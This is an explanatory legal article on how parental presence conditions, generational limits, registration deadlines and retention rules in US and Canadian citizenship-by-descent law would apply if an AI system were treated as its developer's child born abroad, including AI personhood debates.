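# Residence requirements and generational limits on citizenship by descent, applied to AI systems built abroad

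## How citizenship passes to children born abroad

Citizenship is a legal status that ties an individual to a state and brings rights and duties. GLOBALCIT, an observatory at the European University Institute that catalogues the world's nationality laws, defines it in roughly this way and generally treats "nationality" as a synonym. Most people get their citizenship at birth and keep it for life. Some get it because of where they were born, which lawyers call citizenship by birthplace or *jus soli*. Others get it because a parent is a citizen, which lawyers call citizenship by descent or *jus sanguinis*. Lawyers use the term "transmission" for the automatic passing of citizenship from parent to child.

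Many states let citizens pass citizenship to children born abroad without conditions. Others require the parent to have spent a certain amount of time in the country, or limit how many generations born abroad can inherit citizenship. Legislators wrote these rules for human families, but a few legal scholars have since considered whether a robot or an AI system could hold citizenship. Their work raises a hypothetical question about AI systems built abroad. If the law treated such a system as its developer's child, would these rules stop it from inheriting the developer's citizenship?

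### Birthplace and descent

Almost everyone born in the United States is a citizen, whatever their parents' status. President Trump tried to end that rule by executive order, but the Supreme Court struck the order down six to three in *Trump v. Barbara* in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order* (2026).

Fewer than half of countries (43%) grant citizenship by birthplace, according to GLOBALCIT's *The Global State of Citizenship 2025* (2025). Most of those in the Americas attach no further condition, while elsewhere citizenship often depends on where the parents live or were born. In *Inheriting Citizenship* (2022), the legal scholar Scott Titshaw gives a much lower figure, "over thirty countries", probably because he counts only the states that require nothing beyond birth in the territory. An article in Books and Ideas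 gives an older total of 81 countries out of 177 and distinguishes unconditional birthplace rules from those that add a condition, such as the child's habitual residence.

According to GLOBALCIT, every country grants citizenship to at least some children born abroad to its citizens, and most countries with a birthplace rule also use descent. Titshaw finds this agreement remarkable because states closely guard their freedom to set citizenship rules and rarely settle on the same one.

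Citizenship by descent provides for children whom a birthplace rule alone could leave without any citizenship. Suppose a hydrologist from a state that uses only birthplace takes a two-year posting in a country with no birthplace rule and has a baby there. The baby is not a citizen of the host country, which does not grant citizenship for birth on its soil, or of the hydrologist's country, because the birth happened elsewhere. When the posting ends, the hydrologist has a right to go home, but the baby needs a visa. Citizenship by descent also follows an idea that Titshaw traces through property and family law, that children take things from their parents without having to earn them.

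De Groot and Vonk (2018), in *Acquisition of Nationality by Birth on a Particular Territory*, compared the laws of 174 countries. They attributed some worldwide trends to treaties and court rulings that have weakened the old principle that each state alone decides who its citizens are, and others to the considerable freedom states still have. Limits on citizenship by descent for children born abroad are mostly left to states, which is why they vary so much from one country to the next.

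### Four ways to limit descent

More than half of all countries place no restriction on citizenship by descent for children born abroad. Elsewhere, the most common restriction applies when the citizen parents were themselves born abroad. GLOBALCIT reports that in about 20% of countries, such parents either cannot pass citizenship to a child also born abroad or can do so only after living in the country for a set time before the birth. The data come from the *GLOBALCIT Citizenship Law Dataset* (Vink, van der Baaren and colleagues, 2025), which codes the laws in force in 191 states on 1 January 2024, so 20% is about 38 states. The share may have changed since then. *Global Pathways to Citizenship on the Decline*, an article in the Fordham International Law Journal, describes a wider turn towards restriction in which some countries have curtailed citizenship by descent.

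A *parental presence condition* requires the parent to have spent a minimum time in the country before the child's birth. Some laws count physical presence, meaning any days spent there, including visits. Others require residence, meaning that the parent had a principal home in the country, so visits don't count. For example, a woman might be born in her country of citizenship, move to Lisbon with her family at three, and have a daughter there at thirty. If the law requires five years of presence, as American law does in its most common case, the daughter is not a citizen, even though her mother is. Only the parent's time in the country before the birth counts, so the mother cannot meet the condition by moving back the year after.

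Under a *generational limit*, citizenship by descent stops after a given number of generations born abroad. The strictest version, a first-generation limit, allows only one. If a carpenter emigrates and has a son abroad, the son is a citizen by descent, but the son's own daughter, also born abroad, is not. Under a pure limit, this is true even if the son spent ten years working in the carpenter's home town, because only the family line counts. Canada had such a limit until 15 December 2025, and now lets a parent in the son's position pass on citizenship after 1,095 days in the country. GLOBALCIT's 20% includes both absolute limits and limits that residence can lift, so a change like Canada's would not alter it.

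*Registration deadlines* work differently, because the family qualifies but must still act. Suppose two teachers working in a remote province abroad have a child, and the law of their country gives them until the child's first birthday to record the birth at a consulate. If they arrive two months late, the child loses the entitlement. The rule formally concerns the child's claim, but in practice it tests the parents' diligence, because they have to register the birth. A milder version requires only a declaration, with no harsh cut-off. De Groot and Marrero González (2024), in *Steps Towards a Realisation of the Right to Have a Nationality*, a survey of the standards that apply in Europe, note that a state may make citizenship by descent for children born abroad depend on a declaration by one parent or a joint declaration by both.

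The last device, a *retention condition*, applies years after birth. It takes citizenship away from a person who acquired it by descent unless that person comes to live in the country, or declares a wish to remain a citizen, by a certain age. If the age is 25, a woman who has held her father's nationality since birth loses it on her 25th birthday if she has done neither, even if she has travelled on its passport and never heard of the rule. The condition depends on what the child does, and it is the only one of the four devices that takes away citizenship a person already holds. It therefore falls outside what GLOBALCIT's glossary calls birthright citizenship, which depends only on facts at the time of birth.

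States can combine these rules. Canada currently requires a parent to have spent a certain number of days in Canada before passing citizenship to a child born abroad, but only if the parent was also born or adopted abroad. A state could also pass citizenship to the second generation born abroad and then require those citizens to confirm it as adults.

Some laws also limit descent by the sex of the parent. GLOBALCIT finds that in 11% of countries only a father can pass citizenship to a child born abroad. That restriction has nothing to do with ties to the country. De Groot and Marrero González treat it as flatly contrary to current standards, along with any rule that discriminates by ethnicity, race or religion.

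### The reasons for limits and their price

Governments defend these rules mainly by arguing that citizens should have a real connection to the state. Citizens can usually vote, get consular help and move to the country at will, and governments argue that these powers should go to people with some stake in the place. International lawyers call this connection a "genuine link", a phrase from the International Court of Justice's 1955 judgment in *Nottebohm*. Time in the country is a rough measure of it. A parent who spent five childhood years there and remembers none of them passes, while one who speaks the language, owns a house there and visits every winter may fail. Legislators accept this because officials can count days but cannot easily measure attachment.

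Another worry is that, without a limit, one emigrant couple can have citizen descendants indefinitely, none of whom need ever have seen the country. Rules on dual citizenship used to limit this. In 1960 over 90% of countries restricted dual citizenship in some way, so a family that took the nationality of its new home often lost the old one. By GLOBALCIT's count, half of all countries fully accepted dual citizenship by 2024. Families now have less reason to give up an ancestral nationality, so a state that wants to limit how many generations can inherit citizenship has to set that limit in its own law of descent.

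The third reason, ease of proof, is less straightforward. A claim through a parent needs a couple of birth certificates, but one through a great-great-grandfather needs an unbroken chain of them. *Genealogy and Law Without Borders* (2026), a comparison of ten countries' nationality laws, describes Italian consulates that required original records from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and turned applicants away over small differences in a name or date. It also reports that in several African states the constitution guarantees citizenship by descent, but many families never had the documents to show it. A generational limit makes proof easier by shortening the chain. A presence condition makes it harder, because the applicant must also show where the parent was on each of a thousand or more days, perhaps decades ago. Old school reports and tax records may settle this, but they may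 not be enough if the parent moved often.

A residence requirement can treat children of the same parents differently. A woman who has lived in her own country for four years has a son in Singapore. She moves home for two years, then returns to Singapore and has a daughter. If the law requires a parent to have lived in the country for five years before the child's birth, the daughter is a citizen from birth but her brother is not. If the family later moves to the mother's country, the boy will need immigration permission to go with them.

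The more serious harm is statelessness, which means having no nationality. A child becomes stateless when the parents' state refuses to pass on citizenship because of a limit and the state of birth does not grant citizenship by birthplace. More than half of countries do not ordinarily grant citizenship this way, although many make an exception for foundlings or for children who would otherwise be stateless. Over four million people are stateless today, according to GLOBALCIT, and limits on descent account for only part of that number. Under European standards, a state may treat births abroad differently and may distinguish the first generation from later ones, but according to de Groot and Marrero González, a child who would otherwise be stateless must acquire the parent's nationality automatically.

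### From human children to AI systems

Robot citizenship became a public topic in October 2017, after an announcement at an investment conference in Riyadh that Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The announcement appears to have had no legal effect. No decree or amendment to the Saudi nationality law is publicly known to have followed, there is no sign that Sophia gained a right that a court would enforce, and many commentators considered the announcement publicity. Even taken at face value, it was a government's grant of citizenship to an outsider, which is closer to naturalisation than to descent. Sophia's maker, David Hanson, is an American who was working in Hong Kong. If Sophia had been treated as Hanson's child, citizenship under the American rule would have depended on how many years Hanson had spent in the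 United States before Sophia existed, but nobody seems to have raised that question.

The scholarly literature on the episode is small. Tyler Jaynes, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), assumes that states will one day grant citizenship to machines like Sophia and works out what rights a non-biological citizen would need. The Hungarian legal scholar Boldizsár Szentgáli-Tóth has also written on citizenship for robots. Both consider whether such a status makes sense, but neither applies a residence requirement or a generational limit to an AI system. No statute or court decision is known to do so either. The limits themselves are law, but any account of how they would apply to an AI system is an inference from rules written for human children.

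The inference depends on assumptions that contradict current law everywhere. A state would have to recognise an AI system as a natural person, meaning a being with legal standing in its own right, like a human, and unlike a company, which exists because a statute allows it. The state would also have to regard the human developer as the system's parent. Because birthright rules depend on the facts at the time of birth, the law would need to treat the date and place of the system's creation as its date and place of birth.

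The idea that an AI system could have a legal parent is less far-fetched than the idea that it is a person. De Groot and Marrero González explain that, for nationality purposes, a parent is whoever has that status under the law of the state concerned, or under foreign law that the state recognises, whether or not they are genetically related to the child. An adoptive father can therefore be a parent, and a legislature could in principle recognise other kinds of parent. But the standard was made for human children, and a flexible definition of a parent does not show that an AI system is a person who can have one.

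Under this supposition, the four devices would require different things of the developer and the AI system. A presence condition or a generational limit would depend on the developer's history, either days spent in the country or place of birth, and would require nothing of the system. A registration deadline would require the developer to bring a consulate an official record of the system's birth, which no registry now issues. A retention condition would apply to the system itself, which would have to take up residence in the country or declare that it wished to stay a citizen.

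## Whether an AI system can count as a person born to its developer

In a claim to citizenship by descent, a consular officer considers the parent's travel history only after establishing that there is a person, a parent, and a birth with a date and a place. For a human, a birth certificate usually proves all of this. An AI system has no birth certificate, so its lawyer would have to argue for each element separately.

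### "Person" in American law

The main American rules are in section 1401 of title 8 of the U.S. Code, *Nationals and citizens of United States at birth* (2023). It lists who is a citizen from birth, and every entry begins with "a person", a term the section does not define. Paragraph (a) covers a person born in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction. Paragraph (c) covers a person born abroad to two citizens, and paragraph (g) a person born abroad to one citizen and one foreigner.

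Section 1401 is in subchapter III, on nationality, and the definitions for that subchapter cover "child" and "parent" but not "person". The same title of the U.S. Code, *Aliens and Nationality*, elsewhere defines "person" as "an individual or an organization", and a lawyer might try to argue that an AI system is an organization. But Congress limited that definition to subchapters I and II, which deal with general matters and immigration.

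When a statute does not define a term, American lawyers turn to the general definitions at the front of the U.S. Code (2016). The first section extends "person" to corporations, partnerships, societies and similar bodies unless the context indicates otherwise, as it does in section 1401. If a corporation could be "born in the United States", every company registered in Delaware would have been a citizen since registration. A company begins when an official accepts its papers, and it has no mother or father. Even if a claimant counted as a "person" under the general definition, it would therefore still have to show that it was "born".

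An AI system would gain little from that definition anyway, because the bodies it lists are groups of people organised in some legal form. A developer could set up a company to hold the system, but the company would then be the person and would own the system as property.

The same dictionary comes closer to defining birth. In 2002 Congress provided that "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive, meaning that the infant has left the mother's body completely and then shown a sign of life, such as breath or a heartbeat. Because Congress used the word "include", the definition does not expressly exclude anyone else. That is probably the best textual argument for an AI system, but it is weak, because nothing in the dictionary suggests that birth can happen without a mother.

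U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, the federal agency that handles naturalisation, defines a person in its glossary as a human being. The definition, reproduced on Public.Law's *person* page, leaves out non-human entities that the law treats as persons for limited purposes. An officer who followed it would reject an AI system's application at once, though a glossary is not a statute and a court could disagree with it.

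### "Person" in Canadian law

Canada's general definition of "person" is broader. The Government of Canada's *Interpretation Act* (1985) extends the term to corporations in every federal enactment, with no exception for nationality law. A corporation is therefore nominally a person under the Government of Canada's *Citizenship Act* (1985), but it does not qualify for citizenship by birth or descent. The Act gives citizenship to a person born in Canada after 14 February 1977, and to a person born abroad after that date to a parent who was a citizen at the time. A corporation has neither a birth nor a parent in this sense. The Act treats births on Canadian ships and aircraft as births in Canada, but it does not extend the meaning of birth to cover things that are made or registered.

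### Object, company or natural person

The statutes were written for humans and companies, so they leave open how a legislature or court might one day treat an AI system. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) compares three possibilities by legal coherence, meaning whether the law's rules fit together without contradiction. The paper avoids arguing that AI systems deserve rights because they might suffer.

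The law currently treats an AI system as an object, like a car or a dog. The system can cause harm, but only a person, such as its owner, maker or user, can be liable. Alexander and colleagues find that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter takes this view, and they accept it for the systems of 2025. They expect trouble later if people try to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, because the law does not allow anyone to do these things with an object.

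A legislature could instead create a company-like person for the system. Some countries have done this for rivers, but the legal person in those cases is an arrangement under which certain people may act for the river. The state that creates such a person can also dissolve it. This kind of status does not lead to citizenship by descent, because it involves no family relationship. If a Toronto company registers a subsidiary in Dublin, the Toronto firm is called the parent, but the subsidiary is an Irish company regardless of how long its directors have lived in Ontario. Nor could a legislature grant company-like status and later convert it into natural personhood, because, as Alexander and colleagues explain, the law creates corporate persons but only recognises natural ones.

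Only natural personhood leads to ordinary citizenship. A human's legal identity, the official recognition that the person exists, usually comes from birth registration, and states use it to decide who is a citizen. Alexander and colleagues propose a similar route for advanced AI systems. Because most could not have a birth certificate, a court or agency would issue an "existence certificate", modelled on a passport or nationality certificate. They argue that states already have most of the infrastructure needed, since 175 of the 198 states in a World Bank dataset run national identity systems. They want the United Nations to guide the process so that registration rules match across countries.

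The certificate would help a system gain citizenship in general more than citizenship by descent. A government could naturalise a system that held one. Citizenship by descent also requires a parent and a date and place of birth, which a document designed for beings that are not born would not supply by itself. Until a state added those facts or granted citizenship outright, the system would be recognised as a person but stateless.

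Somebody would also have to decide which systems qualify, by choosing and defining criteria such as sentience or rationality and finding out which systems meet them. Alexander and colleagues answer that states have handled hard definitions before. The drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed deeply about who was a refugee, yet officials have worked with their definition for about 75 years. But the drafters had an easier task in one respect, because none of them doubted that refugees were persons.

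### Recognition and birth

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, explain that a baby is a natural person whether or not the state recognises it, although a government that refuses to register the baby can cut the child off from almost every right. Legal systems disagree about whether a human becomes a person at conception, at viability or at birth. For an AI system, Alexander and Simon would look instead to qualities such as sentience and the capacity for self-governance. They do not think large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, meet the leading criteria.

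This account makes it easier to imagine an AI system as a person, but harder to imagine it as a citizen by descent. Descent rules depend on a birth, and on this view an AI system's personhood does not. A system might first meet the criteria for personhood halfway through its development, or after an update three years later. Neither the American nor the Canadian rule provides for someone who becomes a person some time after being created.

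### The case against AI personhood

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The next year 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts objected in an open letter. Alexander and colleagues report that the letter drew on a UNESCO report to argue that calling machines persons is highly counter-intuitive when they lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. The signatories also complained that the proposal confused two kinds of legal status.

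Some opponents would not change their minds even if a machine had those qualities. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored a bill against AI personhood in Ohio, cites the religious doctrine that God made only humans in his image. Alexander and Caviola (2026), who think such bills are premature, quote his remark that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". On this view, scientific evidence about AI sentience is irrelevant, and a developer presumably could not count as a system's parent either.

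Others fear that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon name the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman as prominent critics who hold this view. Alexander and Simon reply that switching a system off is different from deleting it. If the operator saves the system's data and can restart it, the shutdown resembles quarantine or pretrial detention, which the law already allows for humans. They argue that American law would permit a mandatory off-switch on these terms, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

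That reply does not address an objection that bears more directly on citizenship, which is that a single company could copy AI systems to create a very large number of digital persons with a right to vote. Alexander and Caviola take this risk seriously but oppose broad bans, and suggest that a law against AI voting would target it more precisely. Citizenship by descent would make the problem worse, because a developer who had met a residence requirement once could pass citizenship to a million copies, far more than the number of children a human couple can raise.

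Several American states have already legislated. According to Alexander and Caviola, legislators in 12 states had introduced bills against AI personhood between 2022 and September 2026, and four states had enacted them:

- Idaho passed the first in 2022. It also denies legal personhood to animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities.
- North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.
- Tennessee has also enacted a ban.

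More recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further and declare that AI systems are not sentient. They also list things an AI system may not do, such as marry or own property. Wisconsin's bill would have barred AI systems from holding any rights or responsibilities. Since AI systems already had no legal rights, Alexander and Caviola expect the enacted bans to have little immediate effect beyond stopping judges from recognising AI personhood.

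State bans cannot settle who is a "person" under section 1401, because citizenship is a federal matter, but they could still hinder a claim. American states register births and decide most questions of parentage, so a developer in Boise probably could not get Idaho to record an AI system's birth or recognise the developer as its parent. A federal official would then have no state document to rely on.

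### The developer as parent

Recognizing an AI system as a person would not by itself make its developer a parent. The law generally identifies a child's parents by birth, genetics, marriage, consent to assisted reproduction or adoption, and in every case the child is human. Writing the code for an AI system or selling it makes someone its author or supplier, which is not a family relationship.

The nationality statutes do not fill this gap. For the American nationality rules, *Aliens and Nationality* defines a child as an unmarried person under 21, including some legitimated and adopted children. "Parent" includes a parent who died before the child was born. Congress did not say what makes someone a parent, because it could rely on family law for that.

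Canada's Citizenship Act excludes adoptive parents from its automatic rule for births abroad, but adopted children can get citizenship through a separate grant. A developer who adopted a finished AI system therefore could not pass on citizenship automatically, the way a parent by birth can.

Assisted reproduction is a closer comparison. *The Dilemmas of Schrödinger's Citizenship* (Szigeti, 2025) uses it to show that supposedly natural facts can fail to settle who a child's parents are, so somebody has to decide. Deciding that developers are the parents of their AI systems would be a much larger step, because assisted reproduction produces a human baby who needs someone to be responsible for it.

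The legislature would also have to choose a parent. Hundreds of engineers may work on a large system, often as employees of a company that could not itself be a parent in family law. Whoever was chosen might also become responsible for what the system does, because the law sometimes holds parents responsible for what their children do. Even if the law treated one human developer as the system's parent, the American wording would cause another problem because it assumes two parents.

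### When and where an AI system is born

The place of birth determines whether the birthplace rule or the descent rule applies. The date of birth determines which version of the law applies, whether the parent was a citizen at the time, and how much of the parent's time in the country counts. These facts are rarely in doubt for a human child, but building an AI system can take months and use computers in several countries.

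Most of that time is spent on training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the system's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. Once the weights are ready, the developer can release the system to users and run many copies of it, called instances. A law could treat any of four events as the system's birth.

| Event | Reason to choose it | Problem with the date | Problem with the place |
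|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | It is the first step in making the system | The weights have not yet learned anything, and the run may fail | The developer may move the work to another country |
| End of training | The weights are ready to use | Developers often train a system further | The last stage may have run in several places |
| Release | It is public and easy to prove | The developer chooses the day, or may never release the system | Users in many countries may get access at once |
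| Launch of an instance | A particular copy begins to run | Thousands of copies may start in a minute | The copy may move between servers |

The start of training is more like conception than birth. The American definition of "born alive" requires the infant to have left the mother completely, which suggests that a comparable rule should wait until the system is complete. That points to the end of training, although an official could check a release date more easily. Alexander and Simon do not assume that the same weights running on another server would be the same individual. If each running copy is a separate person, neither date fits well, because each copy would need its own birth.

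The place of birth is at least as difficult to determine. Alexander and colleagues recall the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question about which authorities would have jurisdiction over a robot whose body was in one town and whose thinking ran on a server elsewhere. Training raises the same problem when the developer is in one country and the computers are in another. The location of the computers is probably the closest match to a place of birth, but a rule could also use where the developer was working.

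The choice can decide whether the claim succeeds. Suppose a developer who was born in Norway in 1990 to a mother born in Canada is a Canadian citizen by descent and has spent 900 days in Canada. She starts training a system in Quebec on 1 October 2025, then moves the work to a cheaper data centre in Norway. The main training ends there on 10 December. A shorter round of training to improve the system's behaviour ends on 20 January 2026.

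If birth means the start of training, the system was born in Canada and is a citizen by birthplace, so the developer's 900 days do not matter.

If birth means the end of the main training, the system was born in Norway on 10 December 2025, five days before Canada's present test came into force. Under the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Citizenship Act (2025)*, people born abroad to a citizen parent before 15 December 2025 are citizens by descent. The system would qualify regardless of how long its developer had spent in Canada.

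If birth means the end of the final round, the system was born in Norway after the test came into force. Because the developer was herself born abroad, she needs 1,095 days in Canada before the birth. She is 195 days short, so the system is not a citizen.

Now suppose that launching an instance counts as birth, and in March the developer starts one copy on a server in Ontario and another in Oslo. Her connection to Canada is the same as in every other version of this example. The Ontario copy is a Canadian citizen by birthplace. The Oslo copy has the same weights but does not get citizenship, because she still has only 900 days in Canada.

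The same split can occur under section 1401. Training that starts in Texas and finishes in Norway would fall under paragraph (a) if the start counts as the birth. If the end counts, it would fall under one of the paragraphs for births abroad, and only then would the developer's past matter. A system with no known developer could have an easier time under paragraph (f). That paragraph makes a person of unknown parentage a citizen if they are found in the United States before the age of five, unless someone shows before they turn 21 that they were born elsewhere. If AI systems were persons, a system found on a server in Texas might qualify this way if its developer were unknown, but would have to prove where it was made if its developer were known.

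### Whether recognition would date back to birth

A state would probably recognise an AI system as a person some time after it was built. Suppose a developer completes a system in 2026 and a court recognises it as a person in 2040. If the developer met the residence requirement in 2026, the system might count as a citizen from 2026 or only from 2040.

Szigeti calls this the time gap. It arises because lawyers think about citizenship in two ways. On a declarative view, officials only confirm a status that already exists, much as a birth certificate confirms a birth, so citizenship and all its rights and obligations date from birth. On a constitutive view, the state's decision creates the status, so citizenship starts on the day of the decision. Szigeti argues that nationality law needs both views, and that they lead to the same result for most people.

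Germany's constitution lets people whom the Nazi government stripped of citizenship, and their descendants, have it restored. The American law professor Peter Spiro and his two children went to the German consulate in New York in 2013 to collect theirs. Szigeti reads this as recognition that they had been German since birth, although in practice they had been only American citizens until then.

Backdating citizenship can also hurt the person who receives it. South Korea claims the whole Korean peninsula and regards North Koreans as its citizens from birth. Canada and Australia have therefore refused North Koreans refugee status and directed them to South Korea. Israel offers citizenship to Jews who come to settle, and in the 1990s Canada refused refugee status to a Jewish man from Azerbaijan partly because he could have applied for Israeli citizenship. A later Canadian decision moved away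 from this reasoning because Israeli law also requires a desire to live in Israel. If an AI system with backdated citizenship asked another country for protection, that country could likewise refuse and direct it to its country of citizenship.

American and Canadian law both lean towards the declarative view for citizenship by descent. Section 1401 concerns people who are citizens "at birth", and Canada's Citizenship Act treats a person born abroad to a citizen parent as a citizen from the time of birth. Legislatures have also deliberately granted citizenship retroactively. In 1994 Congress extended it to people born abroad before 24 May 1934 to an American mother and a foreign father, as though the change had been law when they were born. Those people were already persons, but a court that applied the same approach to an AI system would have to backdate its personhood as well as its citizenship.

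If recognition in 2040 went back to 2026, the developer or a company would have owned the system, perhaps sold copies of it, and decided when it ran, all while it was legally a person and a citizen. A legislature could avoid this by making personhood begin in 2040, but it would then need to say whether the system's birth date moved too.

The date that counts as the system's birth could change the result of a residence test. Suppose the developer had spent too few days in the country as of 2026, but moved home the next year and stayed. If the system counts as born in 2026, those later years do not count. If it counts as born when it is recognized, the developer can add 13 more years of residence and would pass easily.

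## The United States test: counting the developer's days in the country

If an American official accepted that a developer was the parent of an AI system born abroad, the official would next check how much time the developer had spent in the United States before the birth. Officials often make this check for human families. About 3.2 million citizens born abroad to American parents were living in the United States in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Citizenship for Children Born Abroad* (2022).

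American law has no generational limit, so a family can live abroad for a century and keep passing on citizenship as long as a parent in each generation meets the time requirement. A system completed today would fall under the current version of section 1401.

### Which requirement applies

The requirement depends on the nationality of both parents. If both are citizens, paragraph (c) of section 1401 applies. One of them must have had a residence in the United States or an outlying possession before the birth, but the U.S. Code sets no minimum period. A mother who lived in Denver for a year as a toddler would satisfy the requirement for both parents.

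Paragraph (d) covers a citizen whose partner is an American national but not a citizen. Most such nationals come from American Samoa or Swains Island, the two outlying possessions. The citizen must have been physically present in the United States or a possession for one continuous year. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center's *Chart B* (2026), a guide for immigration lawyers, reports that a federal appeals court interpreted similar words in section 1409 to mean that the parent must not leave the country at all during the year (*Meza-Carmona v. Garland*, 2024). On that reading, even a weekend trip abroad would restart the count.

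Paragraph (g) covers a citizen whose partner is a foreigner ("alien" in the statute). The citizen must have been physically present in the United States for a total of five years before the birth, including at least two years after turning 14. The time can be split into separate periods.

The long requirement for mixed couples dates from 1940. Ginsburg's opinion in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), a Supreme Court case about these rules, describes the reasoning of Franklin Roosevelt's administration. Officials feared that a child born abroad to a mixed couple might turn out "more alien than American in character". They expected a citizen parent with long ties to the United States to offset the foreign parent's influence, which was not a concern when both parents were citizens.

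If an AI system's place of birth is where its training ends, a developer could avoid the five-year requirement by finishing training in an outlying possession, such as American Samoa. Under paragraph (e), a child born in an outlying possession is a citizen if one parent is a citizen who has spent a continuous year in the United States or a possession, whatever the other parent's nationality. The developer would therefore need one year of presence instead of five. Even without that year, the system would be an American national, because section 1408 of the U.S. Code, *Nationals but not citizens of the United States at birth*, gives that status to anyone born there.

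### A developer with no co-parent

All these paragraphs refer to "parents" in the plural. An American who builds a system alone has no co-parent, so none of them applies if read literally. An American and a German who built a system together would fit the wording better, if the law treated both as the system's parents.

Human single parents rely on section 1409, which covers children born out of wedlock. The U.S. Code sets these conditions for a father:

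- clear and convincing evidence of a blood relationship with the child
- American nationality at the time of the birth
- a written promise to support the child financially until 18, unless the father has died
- legitimation, a sworn acknowledgment of paternity or a court ruling on paternity, before the child turns 18.

A developer could promise to support a system financially for 18 years and swear that he is its father, but he could not show a blood relationship. Although the Immigrant Legal Resource Center notes that the law does not require a DNA test and that a birth certificate is generally enough proof, the blood relationship must still exist.

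Under section 1409(c), a child born abroad to an unmarried mother takes her nationality if she had previously spent one continuous year in the United States. This rule looks more promising because it mentions only one parent and has no separate requirement of a blood relationship, but the word "mother" is a problem for a developer of either sex. The Congressional Research Service notes that when a transgender man carries and gives birth to a child, officials handle the case as they would a mother's. That suggests the rule depends on giving birth, which developers of AI systems do not do when they build them.

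The one-year period also no longer applies to most births. In *Morales-Santana*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not set a shorter period for unmarried mothers than for unmarried fathers. It left Congress to choose a single period for everyone and applied the five-year requirement to mothers in the meantime. Congress has not acted, so the one-year rule is still in the Code. The government applies the five-year requirement to births on or after 12 June 2017, the day of the judgment, although the Immigrant Legal Resource Center argues that it should start a day later.

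The one-year rule still applies to some children of two unmarried citizens. If the father has not completed the paternity steps, the mother can rely on one continuous year in the country, as U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) confirmed in *Children's Acquisition of Citizenship Provisions* (2024).

According to Ginsburg, officials originally set the shorter period because they assumed that an unmarried mother would raise the child alone, with no foreign father's influence to counteract. That reasoning would also have favored a lone developer, whose system has no foreign parent. But an unmarried mother now needs five years even if the father has disappeared, so a lone developer is unlikely to be treated better.

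Officials do not always need to identify the second parent. In *Residence in the Twilight Zone* (2019), the immigration lawyer David Isaacson finds it hard to imagine officials refusing an unmarried mother's claim because they suspect that the unnamed father is a citizen. A court might extend this tolerance to a system that never had a second parent, but that would be a large extension, since every human child has had one.

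Married developers would have a somewhat better argument. The State Department's *Obtaining U.S. Citizenship for a Child Born Abroad* requires at least one spouse to have a genetic or gestational connection to the child, which would exclude an AI system, but some courts have been less strict. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center's *Chart A* (2026) describes *Jaen v. Sessions* (2018), in which a man was a citizen from birth through his mother's American husband, although neither of his biological parents was American. In *Kiviti v. Pompeo* (2020), a trial court found that the statute does not require a blood relationship with the citizen parent when the parents are married. These rulings are probably the best authority a married couple could cite for a system they built together. But in *Jaen* one of the spouses was the child's biological mother, and adopting a child does not make it a citizen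 from birth.

USCIS also requires the relevant jurisdiction to recognise the parent as the child's legal parent at the time of birth. A country that first recognised developers as parents years after a system was built would therefore have to backdate the relationship too.

A lone developer's days in the country would therefore count only if Congress rewrote section 1401 or a court interpreted it very generously. The rest of this section assumes that one of these has happened and that the five-year requirement applies.

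### Residence and physical presence

Paragraph (c) requires a residence, meaning a principal home, and the parent's intent does not affect where that residence was. Paragraph (g) counts any time in the country, including visits.

USCIS illustrated the difference in *Defining “Residence” in Statutory Provisions Related to Citizenship* (2019):

| The parent's time in the United States | Physical presence | Residence |
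|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of visits and holiday, with a home and job abroad | Six weeks | No |
| Three summers at a two-month camp, with school abroad | Six months | No |
| A year in hotels, moving every week, with no other home in the country | Probably one year | No, without more evidence |
| Work for nine months a year in eight years out of nine, with the rest of each year in Mexico | Six years in all | Yes |

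Commuters who live in Canada or Mexico and work in the United States cannot use their workplace as a residence. Owning a house does not establish residence unless the owner has lived in it. Long periods at school or university may count, depending on the circumstances. Even a citizen born in the United States can lack a residence there, for example if the mother was only passing through.

Isaacson found that this guidance can make it harder for an American to pass on citizenship if she marries another American than if she marries a foreigner. He imagined an American who grew up abroad but visited the United States for two months every year. By her early thirties, she would have been physically present for more than five years, including over two years after the age of 14, so she could pass on citizenship if she married a foreigner. But if she married an American who had never lived in the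 United States, paragraph (c) would apply, and she could not pass on citizenship because neither spouse would have had a residence there. Isaacson argued that Congress probably did not intend this result, and that officials should return to an older, more generous reading of "residence".

The same thing could happen to two co-developers of an AI system. An American who had spent 62 months visiting the United States could pass citizenship to the system if the other developer were Danish, but not if the other developer were an American who had always lived in Copenhagen.

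USCIS counts a parent's time in the United States toward the physical presence requirement regardless of the parent's immigration status. According to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, this includes time before the parent became a citizen. An engineer who came from India on a student visa, stayed to work and later became an American citizen could count all those years, provided she was a citizen by the time her system was born.

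The test counts only time the parent was physically present in the United States. Absences do not count, however short, even if the parent keeps a home in the country. A developer in Lisbon who trained a system on computers in Virginia and spent every afternoon on video calls with colleagues there would accumulate no time toward the requirement.

### Work abroad

Some time abroad counts as if the parent had spent it in the United States. Paragraph (g) allows a parent to include periods of:

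- honourable service in the armed forces
- employment with the United States government
- employment with an international organisation covered by section 288 of title 22, such as the United Nations
- living abroad as the unmarried, dependent son or daughter of someone in one of these jobs, in that person's household.

A developer who grew up on an American air base in Germany could count that part of her childhood. Work abroad for a private company does not count, even if the company is American. Work for a laboratory with a Pentagon contract probably would not count either, because the laboratory, not the government, employs its staff.

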